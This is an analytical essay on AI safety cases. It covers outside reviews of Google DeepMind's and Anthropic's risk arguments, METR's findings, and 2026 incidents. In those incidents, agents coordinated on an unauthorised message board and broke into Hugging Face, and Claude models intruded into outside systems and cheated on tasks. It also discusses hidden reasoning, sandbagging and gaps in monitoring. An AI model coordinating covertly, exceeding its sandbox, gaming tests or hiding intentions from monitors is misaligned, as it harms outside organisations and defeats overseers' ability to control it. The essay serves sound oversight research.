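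The OECD analysis wasn't specifically about safety cases, but it points to the same problem R.J. Cullen described at nuclear plants, where people write down how a control should work and nobody compares that with what happens. Other research cited by Bengio and colleagues found that even leading AI companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. An incident like OpenAI's should prompt a company to recheck its written claim that the model could not get out. Without a routine for doing this, a company can keep a safety case on file unchanged after events have shown it to be wrong.

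Many frameworks also don't define how much risk is acceptable. Readers have to infer it from what the company does when a model reaches a threshold, such as restricting access or delaying release. Without a stated limit, it is hard to say that a safety case has failed.

### Building the case before the model

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of what it involves. In other industries, engineers build the case as they design the system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI developers usually finish a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe to release because they could not find anything badly wrong.

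They compare this with aircraft engines. Airlines trust an engine because its designers made a long series of decisions that reduced the chance of a dangerous failure. Tests, such as firing birds into the engine, are only one part of the evidence that those decisions worked. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include what to leave out of the training data and which behaviour to reward. A safety case written for release can treat these decisions as already settled.

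Early papers by Buhl and colleagues and by Joshua Clymer and colleagues justify safety cases for AI partly by their use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that this reasoning works only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods. If developers adopt only the name, the industries' experience is not evidence of whether the developers' documents will help.

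The evidence that safety cases work in industry is weak, as Habli has concluded, so even a faithful copy of the industrial method would come with little proof that it works. A better reason to start early is that some training choices determine what evidence can exist later. Bengio and colleagues give an example. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If developers also use that reasoning to give the model feedback during training, the model may learn to hide its suspicious thoughts while still doing what they wanted to prevent. Reasoning that shows no bad intentions would then provide almost no evidence of safety, and developers could not fix this at release, however careful they were.

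Choices made early in development can also make a model safer. Some research suggests that removing dangerous material from the training data works fairly well against complicated abilities such as helping to develop weapons, although nobody can be sure of finding all such material in such large datasets. Feakins, Habli and Morgan sketch how a safety case could include this step. The developer records that it could not remove everything dangerous, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, knowing that this is imperfect, and then adds another technique to reduce the remaining risk. At each stage, someone has to accept the risk that remains or reduce it further. In their sample argument, every hazard has branches for development, release and the period after release.

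The York researchers would also have safety cases cover the developer's organisation. They think arguments about a developer's culture may matter more for stronger systems, because the less anyone can see inside a model, the more its safety depends on the people handling it. Some AI researchers have implied the opposite, that such arguments matter only for weaker systems, since a strong enough model would need technical proof.

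AI developers can reply that their systems are new and the methods are at an early stage. An engine designer knows roughly what the finished engine will do, while an AI developer often finds out what a model can do only after training it. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards it will need. Older industries took a long time to develop their methods. Britain's nuclear engineers wrote safety cases for about twenty years before they set out explicit arguments. AI companies had been writing safety cases for about two years when OpenAI published its guidelines.

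Feakins, Habli and Morgan accept that the field is new, and they expect many of the mathematical methods of safety engineering to work poorly on AI. They don't think this excuses starting a safety case late, and they seem to be right. The field's novelty can justify a cautious conclusion or large, openly admitted gaps, but it is a poor reason to wait until the model is finished. A developer that can't predict what training will produce can still decide beforehand how to contain the model, which results would make it stop, and what kinds of feedback would spoil the evidence.

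OpenAI's guidelines go some way towards this, since they call for an argument before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues. But developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. By then they have chosen that text and the model's basic design, and a leader who can veto the run can do little to change either.

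## What outside reviewers and incidents have shown about AI safety cases

Outside reviews and real incidents have now tested AI companies' safety documents. Reviewers who closely examined several of the documents mostly accepted the companies' conclusions but not all of the reasons for them. In the summer of 2026, two leading companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and the break-ins exposed weak controls that the companies had relied on.

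### Six readers of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. This is an inability argument, like the one in the cyber template, so the company did not have to prove that the model's aims were good.

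The six reviewers each gave about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and published their findings as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. One was Robin Bloomfield, co-author of the Assurance 2.0 framework the team used, while some of the others had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked every step of the argument, made its own list of ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe.

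The reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case, so each guessed at its purposes. Their combined list of 14 included supporting a decision to deploy the model, demonstrating a "safety-conscious development culture", and heading off regulation. These guesses don't show what the company's motives were.

Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and in another paper it had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also couldn't tell whether the case covered only the model or included the tools, memory and safeguards around it. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android. A model that edits Android's code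 has far more ways to do a billion dollars of damage than one that helps a single laboratory with experiments, so the case needs stronger evidence if it covers all of Google.

The case was supposed to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. It relied on the model lacking abilities such as situational awareness and the planning that stealth requires. But these abilities also make an AI agent more useful, so the company was working to give its next models some of them. The reviewers wanted the case to state which observations would mean it no longer held.

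Their most interesting objection was to the claim about stealth. It relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which Google DeepMind said it had supported with threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found no worked examples in the paper, only a short comparison with human employees, and supplied two examples of their own:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
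- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

Neither required any skill at deception. A single bad change got past ordinary controls and did its damage before anyone stopped it.

Knight Capital lost less than the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a full counterexample. Google DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas its paper is about scheming. But if an accidental error can get past a company's controls, so can a deliberate one that looks accidental, and a model wouldn't need to be exceptionally good at concealment to make it. The reviewers' objection seems to succeed, at least for any model that can change important software.

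The test results also fell well short of supporting the conclusion. They gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The results on situational awareness had the same weakness. The reviewers asked how likely each result would be if the claim were false, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but they did not assign probabilities because the results overlapped and the numbers would have been highly subjective. The two people who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

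The reviewers judged the case by the standard for deploying a dangerous system, which is harsh if Google DeepMind meant it only as research. Some of the faults they found were departures from the rules of Claims-Arguments-Evidence, and errors in a diagram don't make a model dangerous. Nobody measured how many of their doubts were false alarms. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit and think its gaps reflect the state of the field as much as anything particular to the company.

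The six reviewers had many of their main doubts when they first read the document, before the structured analysis began, and the more experienced reviewers noticed more of the problems. The reviewers write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing analysis. A company could probably learn a lot quickly from a few experienced readers if it let them send a case back.

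### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has had much better access to Anthropic. The work began as a rehearsal for reports that Anthropic thought its policy might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published the same day.

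METR read the full report, including passages withheld from the public, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure would have made the reasoning poor evidence. Anthropic first answered that the amount of pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. BlackBerry QNX had a similar experience when its engineers asked for particular occasions on which checks were skipped, instead of asking about skipped checks in general.

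An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, so review improved the document. METR still thought that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests, or to act on bad aims without writing them down, and that Anthropic was too confident its tests would reveal this. It accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of experience with previous models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

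The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and raised larger doubts. The reviewers agreed that the risk from the model was very low but not negligible. However, they were "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. They had also caught the model cheating on METR's own tasks in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although the two counts used different procedures.

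METR was also dissatisfied with the evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities, which came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. According to the risk report, none of them believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Someone who read only the risk report would not have known that nearly a third of the respondents had changed their answers.

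METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a company cannot have it when deciding whether to release a model, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the report alone would have justified the release.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR kept this verdict in a second version of the review, written after Anthropic had shared its planned changes.

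### Eight claims and a change of rating

Anthropic organised the misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report much more formally. The section covers models that existed by 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The argument separates misalignment Anthropic already knows about from misalignment it might have missed, and divides the second kind into *pervasive* misalignment, which would show in a wide range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which would show only in some.

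| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic thinks the danger is limited | Whether it expects to prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (claim 2) | Likely (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in severe form (claim 3) | Somewhat likely (claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (claim 4) | Likely (claim 5) |

The other three claims support the table as a whole. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. It lists eight, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Claim 8 is that nobody is likely to have deliberately built misalignment into the models.

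Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight on purpose. Much of the table depends on this claim, because Anthropic repeatedly reasons that it would have seen signs of a problem if there were one, and that only works if the models can't hide the signs. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Both earlier sabotage reports made a similar claim. METR, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with it in October 2025 but was uncertain about it in March 2026.

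Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The report also contains a review of the section by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude seems an odd choice of reviewer because the argument is about whether Claude models could be hiding something.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version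 also led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That verdict supports the rating but removes most of the reasons to trust the same rating next time. Safeguards that work could keep working as models improve, but Anthropic is spending heavily to make its models more capable, which would weaken any argument based on their lack of ability. METR had already relied on limited abilities when it accepted the pilot report a year earlier.

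METR returned to automated research in November and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This goes further than criticising the company's reasoning, because a company is supposed to start acting differently when its models cross a warning threshold. If METR's suspicion is right, the report's overall risk rating was correct, but it failed to identify that the models had crossed the threshold.

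### What reviewers could see and publish

The terms of METR's work changed from one review to the next.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | Effect on what METR published |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Full report, draft internal review, written answers, calls with staff | Check for confidential material | No changes |
| March 2026, sabotage | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | One minor point reworded |
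| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction | Much of the best evidence left out |

Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews. An unused veto can still affect what a reviewer writes, and readers can't measure that effect from the published text. METR did record in each case whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms because Anthropic had since announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators.

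The November reviewers had the best access, but their review is also the hardest for anyone else to check. It came out with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of this evidence.

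Redactions don't always make a report misleading. In March, METR thought that publishing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. In October, the withheld examples would have made the monitoring look worse, so the public got a more favorable picture than the reviewers did. Readers of a redacted safety case therefore need someone who has seen the missing material to tell them whether it would make the case look stronger or weaker.

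### What the break-ins tested

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the break-in surprised OpenAI's officials and came before the company's slowdown in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

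A safety argument that assumes such agents act independently would badly underestimate this danger. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of joining an attack, a developer would expect about 12 to join, and 700 joining would be practically impossible. Once the agents can persuade or copy one another, the 1% figure is almost useless for predicting how many will join. The argument therefore depends on the side-claim that the agents cannot communicate, which OpenAI could have tested directly.

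Anthropic's incidents were less dramatic but are more useful for judging its documents. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real outside systems in three cybersecurity tests. It had found these intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

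Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that one outside partner built all four tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude examined 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out, and the search found the four known intrusions and no others as serious. In March, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different AI models for such important reviews, in case one missed something or covered for another.

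Anthropic's August risk report describes *sandboxing*, or cutting a model off from outside systems, as one of the company's ways of blocking harm during training and evaluations, and it also describes monitoring during both. In these four tests the sandbox was open, and one intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. An engineer could have found the configuration error, which was as easy to check for as the Nimrod's missing fire suppression, by trying to load a web page from inside the test.

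These incidents do not refute the rating of "low", which concerns catastrophes. The models did not cause one, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. But the break-ins weaken claim 5, that Anthropic is likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. For most threats from internal use, its argument for that claim has four steps: a misaligned model would try more than once, some attempts would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and the company would then act in time. If each step has a 90% chance of holding once the previous ones have, all four have a 66% chance of holding. If the monitoring has only a 30% chance of catching an attempt and the other steps stay at 90%, that falls to 22%.

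The January intrusion also affects how we should read METR's March review. METR was reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident, but at the time nobody at Anthropic knew what the early version had done in testing. METR's statement was about the released model and may have been correct. But how much the absence of known incidents tells us depends on how likely the company was to discover them. A clean record is ten times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one if the company would discover a dangerous model's misbehaviour 90% of the time, but only 1.25 times as likely if it would discover it 20% of the time.

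Anthropic's documents were more accurate about the models' character. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with its models. METR's March list of misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 had also included cheating and over-eagerness. So Anthropic knew roughly how its models might misbehave but was mistaken about whether the test environment would stop them.

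Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a pilot exercise by METR uncovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

Another of Anthropic's controls failed without any model misbehaving. In May 2025, the company first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors' conversations ran without these classifiers from then until April 2026, so for eleven months the protection did not cover all use of the models.

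Anthropic reported that gap itself, in the August risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other awkward disclosures, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed that training had exposed models' written reasoning to a good deal of grading pressure, the problem that METR's questions had uncovered in 2025. These disclosures are evidence of Anthropic's candour, but they also give readers reason to trust its controls less.

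The company was less candid on another occasion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints, including one about a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which Anthropic called the intrusions "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled this better. He also listed safety measures that had been commercially very costly, including Anthropic's strong biological safeguards. The expense may be a real sign of commitment, but the contractors' chats show that a company can pay for a safeguard and still fail to switch it on everywhere.

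### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Nobody can yet say how often AI companies' safety documents are right, because they contain so few claims that could be proved wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) criticises companies for not making structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra thinks people are discussing outside auditors before dealing with this problem, even though an auditor needs definite claims to check. A rating of "low", or the earlier "very low", is hard to score when no catastrophe has happened.

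METR asked Anthropic for predictions in both of its sabotage reviews. In 2025 it wanted more forecasts of how models would perform, so that unexpected results would be noticed. In March 2026 it complained that Anthropic's report made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and it asked for clearer statements of the abilities a model would need for sabotage. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped the request for clearer statements from its list of complaints, which suggests that companies can write such statements when reviewers push for them.

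Catastrophes are too rare to test a company's forecasts against, but the company can make testable forecasts about the steps in its safety argument. Before a model is finished, the company could publish the probability that the model will complete a set of week-long tasks, or that it will cheat in more than 5% of runs on tests it has never seen. The company could also forecast what share of deliberately planted violations its monitors will catch, and whether a wider search of old transcripts will turn up an intrusion it missed. Somebody outside the company should choose some of the questions and measure the results. METR has also recommended keeping some alignment tests completely out of development, since otherwise a model may score well only because the company trained it to do well on them.

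Readers could test whether the company's argument adds anything by comparing its forecasts with a sceptic's. For example, the company might give a 95% chance that the next quarterly search will find no missed intrusion, while a sceptic gives 70%. Finding none would favour the company by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Finding one would favour the sceptic by 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6 to 1, and the company would need about six quarters with no missed intrusion found to make up for it. Easy predictions wouldn't help the company, because the sceptic would give them nearly the same probability and the ratio would stay close to 1.

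METR's exercise on OpenAI's monitors could have been a test of this kind if OpenAI had published beforehand how many of METR's attempts it expected its monitors to catch. Readers could then have compared that number with the result.

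## Changes to the document and the way it is challenged

A safety case is weak evidence if its authors could have written much the same document about a dangerous system. Engineers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to make that harder. Most would take weeks or months of work and need no new science, but few have had a proper trial.

### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

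The easiest change is for developers to write down, before running the tests, which decision the safety case is for and what result would make the answer no. A developer who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can get a dangerous model through almost as easily as a safe one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers had to guess what the case was for and set their own threshold for severe harm. It recommends that reviewers ask for the purpose and the threshold at the start.

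*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that a regulator set the risk threshold and that developers show their risks fall below it. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, suggest borrowing aviation's risk matrix, a grid that combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The acceptable probability would be much lower for humanity losing control of its future than for an accident that kills a few dozen people. They also suggest turning safety arguments into fixed rules where possible and recording the argument behind each rule.

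Feakins, Habli and Morgan object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that fixed rules are rigid, whereas safety cases are meant to allow for differences between systems. But a developer can fix the threshold for one decision and still choose how to argue that the system meets it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who normally score each bid for a contract. The safety case set a limit of 5% on how often a pair of scorers could be inconsistent. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time.

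However, a limit is only useful if the researchers say exactly what it applies to, and here they use it in two ways. In one place they apply it to the *difference* between the two kinds of pair, which was −0.2 percentage points, and in another to the 2.8% itself. The AI passes either way, but if the limit is on the difference, an AI pair that was inconsistent 7.9% of the time would also have passed.

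The wording of claims needs the same care. The top claim in Google DeepMind's diagram was that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned, while the abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm through scheming. The reviewers pointed out that the diagram's claim is much broader and that nobody can test the part about misalignment.

A smaller, invented claim shows what rewording can do. Suppose a developer writes, "Our monitoring stops the coding agent from sabotaging our software." Short of a disaster, nobody could show that this is false, because the developer hasn't said what counts as sabotage or how much of it the monitoring may miss. "The monitor catches harmful changes that agent version 3 makes to the payments code" is better, but it still has no pass mark. A testable version would be:

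> The monitor flags at least 95% of harmful changes to the payments code before anyone merges them. To test this, an outside team writes 300 such changes, and we submit them under agent version 3's account. The monitor must flag at least 292. The claim expires after three months, or as soon as we change the agent, its tools or the monitor.

A monitor that catches exactly 95% of such changes has about a 3% chance of passing this test, while one that catches 99% almost always passes. The drawback is that the outside team has to write 300 realistic pieces of sabotage. The claim is also much narrower now, and the developer needs to support a further claim that the team's sabotage resembles what the agent would write. Most of this doubt already applied to the original claim, but the wording obscured it.

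### Looking for hazards before writing the argument

A well-worded claim is of little use if it omits the main danger. Feakins, Habli and Morgan want AI developers to follow other industries by identifying hazards, assessing and controlling them, and only then arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind had considered three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions), but it described them informally and published no log of hazards with their causes and consequences. The reviewers looked for other routes to harm and found some with two steps, in which the current model weakens the company's safeguards and a later model takes advantage.

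In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Richard Hawkins of the University of York sets out a method for keeping developers focused on hazards. It is meant to prevent confirmation bias, assurance that comes after the design is finished, and safety cases written merely as paperwork. The developers write one level of the argument, then look for reasons it could be wrong. They decide how to address each reason, change the system or the argument where necessary, and only then write the next level. Independent reviewers examine the resulting safety case, and the developers keep checking it for as long as the system is in use.

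Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, so the first level of the argument has a claim that each is under control. The developers then raise five doubts.

| Doubt | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Explain why the document is reliable, including who wrote and checked it |
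| Somebody may modify the pump and make it unsafe | Reject the doubt, because tests before release showed that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in ways nobody planned | Train them, audit how they use it and keep the records as evidence |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Justify the way the team compiled it, and give users a way to report new hazards |
| Experience with earlier pumps revealed allergic reactions, which the log omits | Add the hazard to the log, and add a claim that its risk is under control |

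Some of this evidence, such as the audits, can't exist until hospitals are using the pump, so the safety case has to specify what will be collected later.

The example explains the method but doesn't test it, because Hawkins chose the missing hazard himself. He leaves trials on complex systems and trials by independent developers to future work. The best evidence for this approach is still the experience of BlackBerry QNX, whose engineers found more than twenty problems when they recorded their doubts. The second row of the table shows that developers who judge their own doubts can dismiss them too easily, since a test in which nobody managed to tamper with the pump doesn't prove that nobody can.

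The method takes extra time at every level of the argument, so Hawkins tells developers to focus on doubts that could overturn it. He also suggests keeping the answered doubts in a separate view of the diagram, so readers can find them without losing track of the main argument.

### Giving another team the opposite job

A separate team has less reason to dismiss a doubt. Its counter-case can also combine several doubts, each of which the developers might have waved away, into one argument against the decision. The Google DeepMind reviewers brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising:

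- The tests could not show that the model lacked dangerous abilities. They covered a narrow range of tasks, several of the stealth tests overlapped, and nobody had ruled out sandbagging.
- The company relied too much on human oversight. An AI works faster than an employee and can produce more than anyone can check, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and tired supervisors start to trust the machine.
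- The company argued only from tests of the model and gave no evidence about its own organisation and the way it works.

The counter-cases were only part of the review, which took this part-time team three months. Google DeepMind had expected its argument to hold for only about four months. A full-time team would be faster. The review ended after one round, so nobody knows which counter-cases would have held up against a determined reply.

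Anyone can write a counter-case, so the existence of one means little. A safety case is stronger evidence if it withstands a good counter-case. Suppose a capable team finds a flaw that the authors can't answer in 80% of bad safety cases and, by mistake, in 10% of good ones. Withstanding that team's challenge then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5. If the team has only two days and finds such a flaw in 20% of bad cases and still 10% of good ones, the ratio falls to 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.1.

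Some doubts will remain after the argument, and the developer can list them publicly, with the risk each one leaves. Google DeepMind named several defeaters to its own argument but, according to the reviewers, neither estimated the risks they left nor explained why those risks were acceptable. In a more useful entry for the coding agent, the developer might write that the monitor could miss sabotage spread over many small changes, that this leaves a 2% chance of a major outage each year, and that the head of security has accepted the risk until a new test in September. Readers could then combine the entries to find, for example, that ten independent risks of 2% a year leave about an 18% chance that at least one happens within a year.

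Such a list could help attackers, or lawyers after an accident, so a company may need to withhold some entries. The company should at least say that the withheld entries exist and how much of the argument depends on them. A long list can also make a frank company look worse than a careless one that lists nothing, so readers should be suspicious of a short list until a separate team has tried to add to it.

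### From safety case to risk case

Charles Haddon-Cave thought the problems with military safety cases began with their name. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complained that they argued an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why it might not be. His Nimrod Review had recommended replacing them with "risk cases", defined as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". Each aircraft type would have one short risk case for its whole life. The regulator would own it, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role in writing it.

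The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* reproduces the government's replies. Ministers rejected the new name because "safety case" was widely used and well understood, and they thought changing it would cause confusion. But they accepted the new definition for military aircraft and agreed in principle to most of the rest. The main differences from the recommendations were that the officers responsible for operating an aircraft would own its safety case, and that manufacturers would still supply the first version. Feakins, Habli and Morgan therefore go too far when they write that the ministry rejected the risk case as a method.

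Ministers also said they could achieve the intent without the name, which proved optimistic. By 2012 front-line staff were more involved, but the audit panel had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become shorter. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) acknowledged that people had used the term "liberally" and "inconsistently", and that the work often still centred on the equipment.

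A new name might not have helped much either. Under Haddon-Cave's definition, a team must still confirm that risks are under control, and a team that expects good news can do that as easily as it can confirm that an aircraft is safe. When Ryan Greenblatt worried that writing safety cases would distort researchers' thinking, a reader of the Redwood Research blog replied that calling the document a risk report would hardly make them write more about extreme dangers. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, and METR has still found some of the reports' conclusions poorly supported.

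Clymer and colleagues revived the idea in a different form, keeping the safety case but having outside experts write a risk case to go with it. The two sides would answer each other several times, partly in person, before the regulator decided. Regulators would pay for some of this work so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case. The proposal responds to Leveson's complaint that safety arguments often omit important threats and that the people judging them may not notice. Bengio and colleagues later recommended pairing the two cases for the same reason.

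Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case. They are right about his intent, but the AI version seems better than the original because different people argue for and against the system's safety. The people writing the risk case start from the ways the system could cause harm, so they can also raise threats the developer never mentioned, which a counter-case that only answers the developer's argument would miss.

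### Claims that can lapse

Even a safety case that survives all this can go out of date. Users find new ways around a model's safeguards, and developers give it new tools. Many applications also rely on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out. In a through-life or "dynamic" safety case, its writers attach a measured indicator to a claim and state in advance the range in which the claim holds. If the indicator leaves that range, the claim and every claim that depends on it lapse until somebody has investigated. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), the idea already appears in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products.

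The bid-scoring system could use inconsistency as its indicator. To go beyond what Lee and colleagues did, suppose the system handles 200 bids a month, and the government brings back the second human whenever the AI and its human partner are inconsistent on more than ten of them. If the true rate of inconsistency stays at 2.8%, this trigger will cause a false alarm about once every three years. If a model update raises the rate to 8%, the trigger has a 93% chance of going off within a month.

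This indicator takes almost no extra work because the government already has both scores. But inconsistency would also fall if the human got lazy and started copying the AI, so the government should investigate a sudden fall too. Finding a good indicator is much harder when the danger is a model that hides what it is doing.

Some triggers for reassessing a safety case need no measurement. The Google DeepMind reviewers would require reassessment after any model update, new use or new information about threats. A trigger also needs a consequence, and Clymer and colleagues would have a regulator immediately revoke a system's certificate if new evidence invalidated its safety case. Revocation is easier for a system whose work people can take over than for a model that millions of people use at work.

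### Scoring the authors' forecasts

Along with indicators of whether a claim still holds, a safety case could include scored forecasts, which show whether its authors were too confident in the first place. These could be the kind of predictions that METR has asked Anthropic for, each with a probability, a date and an outsider to decide whether it came true. Google DeepMind's four-month limit could have been such a forecast if the company had attached a probability and said what result would prove it wrong.

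The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a company gives ten predictions a 95% chance each, and eight come true. Its score is

(8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 = 0.1825

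A critic who gave each prediction 80% would have scored 0.16. The gap of 0.0225 is the square of the difference between the company's 95% forecasts and the 80% that came true. This part of the score measures calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match what happens. Ten forecasts are too few for a firm conclusion, because a company with perfectly calibrated 95% forecasts would still do this badly about 9% of the time. Readers would need to pool the results of several safety cases.

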